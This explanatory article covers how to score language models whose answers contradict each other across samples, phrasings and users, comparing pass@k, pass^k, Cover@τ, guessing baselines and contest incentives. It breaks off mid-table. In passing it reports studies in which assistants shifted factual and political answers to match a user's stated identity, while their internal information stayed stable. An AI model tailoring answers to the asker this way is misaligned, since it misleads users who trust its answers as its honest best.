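# How to score AI models that give contradictory answers across samples, phrasings and users

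## How contradictory answers can look accurate

A large language model can answer "yes" to a question in one run and "no" in the next. Its answer can also change when someone rewords the question or when a different person asks it. To measure the model's accuracy, researchers have to turn these conflicting answers into one score. They do this in many ways, and a model that contradicts itself can beat a consistent model on one score and lose to it on another. Much of the difference depends on how a score treats covering, which means giving different answers across samples or contexts so that at least one is right. A sample is one answer drawn from a model. The context is everything around a question that may change the answer while the facts stay the same, such as the wording or the asker.

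Covering is much older than language models, and a football hoax is a clear example. On 13 July 2014 Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. The Twitter account @FifNdhs appeared to have predicted this. Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, listed five of its tweets, all from well before the match. One read "Prove FIFA is corrupt", referring to football's governing body. The other four predicted a 1–0 German win, a win in extra time, a goal by Götze and a goal in the second half of extra time. Tens of thousands of fans took the tweets as evidence of a fixed match, according to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014), and the account gained more than 45,000 followers. Screenshots then showed that the owner had posted "dozens and dozens" of predictions,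 as BuzzFeed News put it, and had deleted the ones that failed, including one that Argentina would win on penalties.

The four surviving predictions were all true and their time stamps were genuine, but the audience didn't know how many other tweets there had been. Lumley wrote that Twitter can prove that you made a prediction, but "it can't prove you didn't also make a different ...". A single tweet predicting Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final would have been worth attention, because hardly any list of plausible guesses would have included that score. A copycat account after the next Super Bowl was harder to catch because its owner kept it private until the wrong predictions had been deleted.

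Baio (2014), in *How to Flawlessly Predict Anything on the Internet*, called the hoax an update of a classic confidence game. Stojanovski (2016), in *How to Recognize Online Scams*, quotes the older version from John Allen Paulos's book *Innumeracy*. A would-be adviser writes to 32,000 investors, telling half that a stock index will rise and the other half that it will fall. The next week the adviser writes only to the 16,000 who received the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After six rounds, 500 people have seen six correct forecasts, and the adviser asks each for $500. By then the adviser has sent 63,000 letters, and exactly half were right. The adviser didn't have to delete the wrong forecasts, because the contradictory letters went to different people.

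### Why one model contradicts itself

A language model can produce the same pattern without a swindler. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) define such a model as a conditional probability distribution. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program then samples, or draws, one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero always selects the most likely one (Foster, 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*).

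For a yes-or-no question, the chance that a model answers "yes" to a given prompt is the total probability of all the texts that end in "yes", whatever reasoning or phrasing comes before. If that chance is 0.7, about three runs in ten will contradict the other seven. Each user sees one draw from this distribution over answers.

A model's output often varies between runs of the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences that sometimes change which token is chosen. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens,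 then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those answers hardly contradict each other, but the same rounding could decide between two contradictory answers that are nearly equal in probability.

A model can express uncertainty by giving different answers across samples. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, imagine a model that matches a survey of opinion on whether the Earth is flat, answering "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. In about one conversation in ten, this model would assert with full confidence that the Earth is flat. Only someone who compared many runs would see the doubt. Real models also vary like this on some questions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, switching between options A and B on almost every sample of a question about being disconnected, though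 this was among the most variable examples in the data.

However, how often a model gives each answer is a poor measure of its confidence. Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the odds were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before it answered, chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. Unanimous samples can therefore fail to reflect probabilities stated in the prompt.

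Rewording a question can also make a model contradict itself, even when sampling adds no randomness. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions from three benchmarks, using seven equivalent phrasings of each question and five samples per phrasing. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, two samples from the small open model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Rewording changed correctness more often than resampling did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of its questions right, which left little room for change.

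A model that is sensitive to presentation can look random. In one version of a matching game, Foster gave the models two actions with symmetrical payoffs. When Gemma 4 reasoned, it chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled choices split evenly and looked like coin flips, although each one was predictable from the order of the actions.

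A model may also adapt its answers to the person asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how assistants from six developers answered questions on Catalan independence when the user stated a political identity. On a scale where low numbers favor union with Spain, one assistant's mean answer was 1.74 for strongly unionist users and 9.81 for users strongly in favor of independence. It gave nearly all of these answers only after the testers pressed it. Grok leaned unionist whoever asked. Independence is a matter of opinion, so neither pattern makes an assistant wrong about a fact, but stated identity affects factual answers too. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) put TruthfulQA questions to Llama 3.3 70B under different user identities. The model's answers changed with the identity, while the factual information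 that could be read from its internal states stayed highly stable. This suggests that ignorance does not explain the changes, since the model had much the same information available for every user.

A tester can measure how much answers vary from sampling by repeating a prompt word for word, from phrasing by rewording it, and from the user by changing only the user's stated identity. The last two tests require enough samples of each version to average out chance.

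None of them requires an intention to deceive. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. It never settled on an object at the start, so it had none to lie about. Shanahan and colleagues also hold that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs or intentions. Someone who rejects that view can still count covering in the same way, because the count depends only on the answers.

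### What a score can grade

A grader can look at one answer, at a set of answers, or at the whole distribution from which they come.

Grading one answer means drawing a single sample and checking it against the facts. The average result is single-answer accuracy, the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right. For the World Cup account, this would mean picking one tweet at random from all the tweets, including those the owner later deleted.

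Grading a set means drawing several answers, from one prompt or from several contexts, and applying a rule to all of them together. The rule might require that at least one answer is right, that none are wrong, or only that they can all be true at once. The World Cup account passes the first rule and fails the other two.

Grading the distribution means comparing the model's chances of giving each answer with what turned out to be true. A grader can estimate those chances from many samples. Asking the model for a probability is different, because a reply of "70% likely yes" is a single answer that contains a distribution. Wagner and Abend argue that such explicit reports are the sounder way to learn how likely an event is, because the chance of producing an answer and the chance that the answer is true are different quantities.

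### Ten questions the model cannot tell apart

Suppose that a model faces ten yes-or-no questions and nothing it has learned helps it to separate them. Seven have the answer "yes" and three have the answer "no". Since the questions look alike to the model, its chance of saying "yes" is the same for all ten. Call that chance *q*. A "yes" is right on 0.7 of the questions and a "no" on 0.3 of them, so the expected single-answer accuracy is

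0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *q*.

The result rises in a straight line with *q*, and the best choice is *q* = 1.

| How the model answers | Expected right among the seven "yes" questions | Expected right among the three "no" questions | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Yes" 70% of the time | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Coin flip | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

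The same holds for any number of possible answers. Let *p* be the share of questions on which a given answer is right and *q* the chance that the model gives that answer. The model cannot match its answers to particular questions, so whether it gives an answer is independent of whether that answer is right, and expected accuracy is the sum of *p* × *q* over all the answers. Because the *q*s add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of the *p*s and can't exceed the largest *p*. It equals the largest *p* only if the model always gives the answer that is most often right, or divides its responses among answers that tie for most often right. If the model can tell some questions apart, the same argument applies within each group of questions that it can't tell apart.

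The middle row of the table shows what psychologists call probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) uses the same figures. If two buttons give a reward on 70% and 30% of trials, someone who always presses the better one is rewarded 70% of the time, while someone who matches, pressing them 70% and 30% of the time, is rewarded 58% of the time. In the paper's experiments, people came close to matching in early trials of the two-button task and later moved toward the better button. Baboons mostly favored the better option.

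Single-answer accuracy therefore penalizes covering, by 12 points for matching and 20 for the coin flip. The penalty depends on the questions. If five of the correct answers are "yes" and five are "no", every value of *q* gives 0.50 and there is no penalty. Models that behave differently can also get the same score. An accuracy of 0.58 may come from a model that matches at random or from one that gives the same answer on every run and is right on 58% of a longer test. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that, over ten repetitions of a benchmark, models with almost identical overall accuracy differed sharply in how consistently they answered a given question.

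The penalty also holds only on average. Always answering "yes" gets seven out of ten answers right on every run, while the matching model gets eight or more right on about 12% of runs. Someone who ran the matching model twenty times and published only the best run would have a better than 90% chance of reporting at least eight. Like the World Cup trick, this depends on hiding the other nineteen runs.

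Some common scores reward a model for covering both answers, even when no answers are hidden. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of *k* samples is right. With *k* = 10, the coin flip scores 0.999, while the constant "yes" stays at 0.70. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule (one under which honest probabilities do best on average), also ranks the coin flip above the constant "yes" if the grader treats the model's chances of giving each answer as its stated probabilities. On both scores, the constant "yes" comes last of the three models, although it has the highest single-answer accuracy.

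## Scores that give credit if any sample is right

Pass@k puts the coin flip ahead of the constant "yes" because it depends only on the best of *k* samples. Researchers also call it coverage. If each independent draw is right with probability *p*, all *k* draws are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so for one question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its questions. With *k* = 1 it equals single-answer accuracy.

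Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right, rises quickly with *k*. Brooker's *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* illustrates this with a twenty-sided die on which one face counts as success. Each roll succeeds 5% of the time, but pass@25 is 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%. Benchmark scores rise more slowly because the questions differ in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that the chance of failing a single question falls exponentially with *k*, but the share of questions left unsolved falls only as a power of *k* if very hard questions are common enough.

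### Estimating pass@k

A tester could estimate pass@5 by drawing five samples per question and checking whether any is right, but the result would be noisy. The usual method is to draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* right ones, and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no right answer.

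Suppose that three of ten samples are right and the tester wants pass@5. The ten samples contain 252 sets of five, and 21 of those sets contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. This method is unbiased because any five of the ten independent samples are themselves five independent samples. Each set therefore gives the correct value on average, and so does the average over all sets. Taking 3/10 as the value of *p* and computing 1 − 0.7^5 gives 0.83. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because errors in the estimate of *p* raise the calculated chance of five failures more than they lower it.

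This estimator is still standard. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies it to 256 samples per problem and reports pass@*k* for five values of *k* between 1 and 256, because a model's pass@1 can go up while its pass@256 goes down.

### The answers that maximize pass@k

Suppose that a question has several possible answers, that answer *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, and that the model gives it with chance *qᵢ* on each draw. The expected score is the sum over all answers of

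*pᵢ* × [1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)^*k*].

Raising *qᵢ* slightly increases this sum at the rate *k* × *pᵢ* × (1 − *qᵢ*)^(*k* − 1). At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every answer that the model ever gives. If it weren't, the score would improve if a little probability moved from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rates equal and solving for *qᵢ* shows that

1 − *qᵢ* is proportional to *pᵢ*^(−1/(*k* − 1)), capped at 1.

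For an unlikely answer, the formula can put 1 − *qᵢ* above 1. The cap then sets *qᵢ* to 0, so the model should never give that answer and should divide the probability among the others. With *k* = 1 the rate is *pᵢ*, so all the probability goes to the most likely answer, as in the earlier argument about single-answer accuracy.

For the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, *q* is again the chance that the model answers "yes", and the condition becomes (1 − *q*)/*q* = (0.3/0.7)^(1/(*k* − 1)).

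| *k* | Best chance of saying "yes" | Pass@k | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.999 | 0.51 |

A model that always says "yes" scores 0.70 in every row. With two samples, the best strategy is probability matching, which here means saying "yes" 70% of the time. With ten samples, the best strategy is almost a coin flip, even though "yes" is right for 70% of the questions. One "yes" among the ten samples earns full credit when "yes" is right, so further ones add nothing, but without a "no" the model gets no credit on the three questions in ten where "no" is right.

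With more than two answers, the distortion can be larger. If three answers to a question have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, the best model at *k* = 2 gives the first answer two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time and the third never, because of the cap. At *k* = 10, the shares are about 39%, 35% and 26%. The third answer now makes up about a quarter of all samples, and single-answer accuracy is 0.37, compared with 0.60 for always giving the first answer. As *k* grows further, the best shares approach equality whatever the probabilities are, so the samples show less and less of what the model knows.

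All this applies to a model that cannot identify the right answer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimal model for the case where the training process can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That model shifts probability toward the right answers.

The score also depends on whether the answers are drawn independently. Someone choosing all *k* answers together would pick the *k* most likely ones, without repeats. On a yes-or-no question, two answers chosen this way always include the right one, whereas ten independent draws from a model that gives each answer half the time still miss it about once in a thousand questions.

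### How far a list of guesses gets

A high pass@k should therefore be compared with guessing. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for two benchmarks from the early period of large-scale repeated sampling. Bradley Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of the problems in MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The increase might mean that small models have hidden ability, or it might mean that many MATH problems have answers like 2 or 12, which 10,000 attempts will eventually include.

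To separate these explanations, Yona and colleagues compared three ways to produce up to 1,000 answers to each of 128 MATH test problems. The first was ordinary sampling from a model. The second used a fixed list of the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, the same for every problem. The third took at most ten samples from the model and filled the remaining places from the list.

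Every Pythia model did worse than the list. Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, did better, but by less than its raw score suggests. With 1,000 answers per problem, its samples covered 97% of the problems, ten samples plus 990 guesses covered 91%, and guesses alone covered 73%. The last 990 samples covered six percentage points more than 990 guesses did, or about eight of the 128 problems.

The list did even better on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities. There the guesses came from the training answers to the same type of question. With enough attempts, the list beat the models' own samples, and the mixture beat both. Some question types were very hard for the models but had few possible answers.

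Yona and colleagues express the gain over guessing as a normalized coverage:

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

A value of 1 means the model covered everything the list missed, 0 means it did no better than the list, and a negative value means it did worse. For Llama-3-70B at 1,000 samples, the result is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. For the mixture, it is 0.67.

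For yes-or-no questions, the same formula works only when the list has one entry. For the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, that entry is "yes" and covers 0.70 of them. Against that baseline, the constant "yes" scores 0, probability matching −0.40 and the coin flip −0.67. A list with two entries contains both answers and covers every question, so no model could improve on it. The denominator is then zero and the normalized score is undefined.

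The comparison favors the list in one respect, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, because its 1,000 guesses are all different, while a model repeats itself and may produce far fewer distinct answers. A model could therefore score below the list even if it has some ability to solve the problems. So they also read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the best of the models that scored below the list, reached the right final answer. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one problem, two cyclists start 13 miles apart and ride toward each other, and the task is to find how far one of them, Mike, has ridden when they meet. The response correctly says 5 miles, but it gets that answer by having the other cyclist ride 10 miles, which would make the total 15 miles instead of 13. Ten responses from one weak model can't show how common this is elsewhere, but they do show that grading only the final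 answer can give credit for a lucky guess.

Later work has found the same problem in newer benchmarks. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100%. Random guessing would do as well, since picking one of the 30 answers at random each time gives a 97% chance of hitting the right one within 100 attempts.

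Yona and colleagues subtract a baseline from the score, while Dragoi and colleagues replace it with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its samples. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights *k* × (1 − τ)^(*k* − 1). At *k* = 1, every threshold has equal weight. At large *k*, almost all the weight falls on thresholds near zero, where one lucky correct answer is enough for a problem to count.

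In the ten-question example, a threshold of 0.8 reverses the ranking that pass@10 gives. The constant "yes" is right every time on seven questions and scores 0.70. The matching model is right at most 70% of the time on any question and the coin flip 50% of the time, so both score zero. At a threshold of 0.2, both score 1 and the constant "yes" still scores 0.70. The choice of τ decides whether the score rewards covering, so reporting only one threshold can hide as much as reporting only one *k*. On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that the Qwen model solved 14.9% at a threshold of 0.2 and 1.1% at 0.8. The best version after further training solved 33.6% and 23.3% at the same thresholds.

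A benchmark can also report how easy its answers are to guess. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) does this for puzzles with many acceptable solutions, by dividing the number of acceptable answers by the number of answers within a stated size limit. The result is the chance that one uniformly random guess succeeds, which the formula at the start of this section converts into a pass@k baseline. However, the result depends on the size limit, since a looser limit admits more wrong answers, and a guesser who knows which answers are common can do better than uniform guessing. The training-set list of Yona and colleagues is a tougher test, but such a list usually doesn't exist for essays or long programs.

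### Best-of-N scores for predicted paths

Researchers who predict the movements of cars, pedestrians and aircraft faced this problem before language model researchers did. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so one predicted path can't be right in every case. These researchers commonly let the model produce *N* paths and measure the error of the one closest to the actual path. Training the model on that error teaches it to spread its paths out.

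Thiede and Brahma (2019) argue in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, for large *N*, the model that minimizes the best-of-N error produces approximately the square root of the true probability density of outcomes, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. If one position is 81 times as likely as another, the model makes it only about nine times as likely. The model spreads its samples out this way because another sample barely reduces the expected error where samples are already dense, but can prevent a large miss where they are sparse.

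They checked this on a bell curve. They drew 50,000 true outcomes from it, then 256 predictions from flatter or sharper versions of the same curve, and measured the distance from each outcome to the nearest prediction. The average distance over 100 repetitions was smallest when the predictions came from the square root of the true curve, which is a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide.

That check used one dimension, and a simple scaling argument gives milder flattening in higher dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the distance to the nearest of many samples is proportional to the local density of samples raised to the power −1/*d*. Minimizing the average distance then gives a density proportional to the true one raised to the power *d*/(*d* + 1). This power is 1/2 on a line and 2/3 on a map, where the ratio of 81 would shrink to about 19. Both powers flatten the distribution. Using real data from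 highways and pedestrians, Thiede and Brahma found that sharpening the learned distributions made the true positions more probable, as one would expect if training had flattened them.

The flattening is weaker here than under pass@k, where the best shares become equal as *k* grows. A nearly correct predicted path still earns most of the credit, so the model doesn't need a sample exactly on every outcome.

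Best-of-N error remains a standard measure. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) use it in *FlowATC* for aircraft around San Francisco, with up to 20 predicted paths for roughly the next two minutes. They also explain that it isn't enough for air traffic control, because a controller needs to know how probable a conflict is at a given place, and best-of-20 error ignores where the other 19 paths went. In one of their constructed examples, widely scattered predictions had a best-of-20 error comparable to that of predictions concentrated on the two plausible maneuvers. They therefore add a second score, the logarithm of the probability density at the aircraft's true position, with the density estimated from 50 sampled positions. The scattered predictions do clearly worse on this score. Thiede and Brahma had also recommended reporting a score of this kind next to the best-of-N error.

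### Several entries in one contest

People also spread their entries across different outcomes when a contest rewards only the best entry. Three yes-or-no events have eight possible combinations of outcomes, so someone who submits a different entry for each combination is certain to have one that is right about all three events. Exactly 12 of the 24 predictions in those entries are right whatever happens. The contest ignores every entry except the best, so the entrant doesn't have to delete the failures, as the account that "predicted" the World Cup final did.

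In some betting pools, a person can submit many entries and win if any one of them comes first. In pools on March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, each entry predicts the winners of 63 games, so covering every possible outcome would take 2^63 entries, or about nine quintillion. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (2024) describes a 2023 pool that charged $100 per entry, allowed up to 100 entries per person and paid $1 million to a sole winner. Decary, Bergman and colleagues looked for sets of entries whose best member would score as high as possible. Their best set of 100 had an estimated 2.2% chance of the top prize. The pool had 12,605 entries, so 100 entries chosen without special skill would have had a chance of about 0.8%.

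How much the entries should differ depends on how many there are. *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools* (Brill, Wyner and Barnett, 2023) studies a simplified contest with 63 independent yes-or-no events, where the more likely outcome of each has probability *p*. The contestant submits *n* random entries, and only the one with the most correct predictions counts. With one entry, it is best to pick the likely outcome every time. As *n* grows, the best entries become more random, until each picks the likely outcome of an event with probability *p*. This is probability matching, which is also the best strategy for two samples of a single yes-or-no question. With ten samples of a single question, the best strategy is almost a coin flip, because ten samples can easily cover both answers. No practical number of entries can cover every combination of outcomes for 63 events, so entries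 far from the likely result would mostly be wasted.

A contest in which only the winner gains anything can distort forecasts even when each person submits only one. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and one who believes it has probability 0.9. A proper scoring rule scores them, but only the higher score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If they instead report a probability above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. The proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best strategy, because the forecaster now cares about rank rather than expected score.

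Contestants do act on this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest for statistical models of March Madness, said he modeled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The gain can be modest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probabilities and faced 30 others. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two questions.

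Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions to a contest doesn't always remove the problem, though many forecasters had assumed that enough questions would. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true chance of every event, always 0.9 or 0.1, and the others know nothing and say 0.5. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by reporting 0.7 and 0.3, because moderate forecasts protect a lead against bad luck. A strong contestant therefore gains from caution, whereas a weak one gains from exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants will be nearly honest, which require both to think they can win and to be quite uncertain about what the other will report.

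Organizers can restore honest incentives by paying every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer. For contests that keep the single prize, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is

1/2 + (own score − rival's score) / 2.

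A forecaster can't affect the rival's score, so they can raise this chance only by raising their own expected score, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to do that. In the example above, with the squared-error score that Witkowski and colleagues use, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 49.4% of the time by reporting 0.95. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly best in any contest that picks its winner without randomness.

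The drawback is that a worse forecaster often wins. A version for many independent events holds a lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster gets the prize approaches 100%.

These lotteries are designed for one report per person. Each extra entry would be an extra ticket, so the organizer still has to limit entries and make sure they come from different people. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster could improve their own score relative to the average by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts. Paying each entry for its own accuracy would remove the gain from covering every combination of outcomes, without any lottery. The eight entries on three events would then earn no more per entry than coin flips.

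### When one right answer is enough

Pass@k is still useful to someone with a reliable verifier, a procedure that can tell which of several answers is right, because they need only one right answer and can discard the rest. A programmer who wants code that passes a complete set of tests, for example, can ignore 99 failed attempts if one other attempt passes. Brooker dislikes the score in general but accepts it for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, because failures then fall exponentially as cost rises linearly.

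Computer-checked proofs fit this case well. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If one proof in a thousand attempts passes, the theorem is proved, and the failures have only used computing time. Covering does no harm here either. When nobody knows whether a statement is true, the model can try to prove it in half of its attempts and refute it in the other half. These attempts contradict each other, but only a valid proof will pass, and consistent rules of logic can't allow valid proofs of both a statement and its negation. Guessing isn't a worry either, because no list of common proofs would settle a new theorem. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but only once, however many attempts the model makes.

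Now suppose the question is whether a company will still exist in ten years, and the user must decide today. Ten samples from the model with the best pass@10 score will almost certainly contain both "yes" and "no". One of these is right, but the user can't tell which, and already knew the answer was one of the two. The benchmark's grader can tell only because it has an answer key. Pass@k measures whether someone with that key could find a right answer among the samples, so the defense works only if the user has an equally good way to check answers.

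Most verifiers are useful but imperfect. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its samples, and a test accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, the test would accept about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. Pass@k is practically 1, but an accepted answer is right only about half the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion.

Drawing more samples can even make results worse. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, analyze a system that draws *N* answers, rates them with an imperfect reward model (a model trained to estimate answer quality) and submits the *k* with the highest ratings. As *N* grows, so does the chance that wrong answers with high ratings will fill all *k* places. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square root of *N*/*k*, multiplied by the typical rating error, until the system fails completely. They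 propose discarding rare answers before comparing ratings, and prove that this method doesn't get worse as *N* grows. On mathematics problems, it beat both ratings alone and majority voting alone. But it loses some coverage, because it usually discards a right answer that appears only once in many samples.

A user with no verifier can take the most common answer, but a good pass@k doesn't guarantee that this will work. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, point out that pass@k depends only on the total probability of right answers, while a vote also depends on how the wrong ones are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. A vote over many samples will be right. If a change to the model raises the right answer to 45% and puts the other 55% on one wrong answer, pass@k rises, but the vote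 will be wrong. Yang and colleagues observed such losses with a sampling method that favors responses that already have a high probability under the model. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, a vote over eight samples became less accurate, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

Voting doesn't solve the problem in the running example either. A majority vote over ten samples from the matching model would be right on about 66% of the questions, close to the 70% that always answering "yes" would get. The model that is best for pass@10 answers "yes" only 52% of the time, and a vote over ten of its samples would be right on about 52% of the questions, with ties decided by a coin flip. A user who can't check the answers would do better than either vote by always answering "yes".

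## Scores that require every sample and every phrasing to be right

A user who can't check the answers, and who will rely on the model many times, needs it to be right every time. Pass^k measures this. It is the chance that all *k* samples are right. If each independent sample is right with probability *p*, then for one question

pass^k = *p*^*k*,

and a benchmark's pass^k is the average of this quantity over its questions. With *k* = 1 it equals single-answer accuracy. As *k* grows it falls, because one failure is too many, whereas pass@k rises.

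For the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, pass^k puts the constant "yes" first:

| How the model answers | Single-answer accuracy | Pass^2 | Pass^5 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Yes" 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

No mixture of answers can beat the constant "yes" here. If answer *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* and the model gives it with probability *qᵢ*, the expected pass^k is the sum of *pᵢ* × *qᵢ*^*k* over all answers. Since *qᵢ*^*k* is never larger than *qᵢ*, pass^k can't exceed single-answer accuracy, which is highest for the constant "yes". Pass^k also penalizes mixing answers when doing so leaves single-answer accuracy unchanged. If "yes" is correct for five of ten questions and "no" for the other five, the coin flip and the constant "yes" both have an accuracy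 of 0.50, but the coin flip's pass^2 is only 0.25.

### Two models that are right 60% of the time

Suppose that a steady model is always right on 60% of a benchmark's questions and always wrong on the rest. An erratic model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Their averages are identical, but the other scores are far apart:

| Score | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
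| Pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Pass@20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Pass^20 | 0.60 | 0.00004 |

Two samples per question are enough to distinguish the steady model from the erratic one. Pass^2 equals the square of single-answer accuracy plus the variance of *p* across questions. The squared accuracy is 0.36 for both models. The variance is 0.24 for the steady model, the largest possible at this accuracy, and zero for the erratic model, so their pass^2 scores are 0.60 and 0.36. Pass@2 contains the same information, because pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the single-answer accuracy.

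Which model is more useful depends on the user. Someone who works with the steady model can learn which questions it gets wrong and stop asking them. The erratic model's mistakes are unpredictable, but repeated sampling can remove them. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over 101 samples would raise the erratic model's accuracy to about 98% and leave the steady model's at 60%. Pass^k ranks the steady model first because it assumes the user acts on each answer separately.

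### Estimating pass^k

The usual estimate resembles the one for pass@k. If *c* of *n* samples are right, it is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain only right answers. If nine of ten samples are right, 126 of the 252 sets of five contain no mistake, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.50. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced both the score and this estimator in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools.

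A shortcut is to compute (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which gives 0.59 in the same example, but this estimate is too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that raising a probability to a power is a convex operation, so lucky samples raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it.

### Twenty attempts at the same business task

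These scores differ most for agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, whose benchmark has 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks with a simulated user, played by another language model, and uses tools to change records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet a condition. Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times, starting from the same records each time.

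| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks passed 1–19 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
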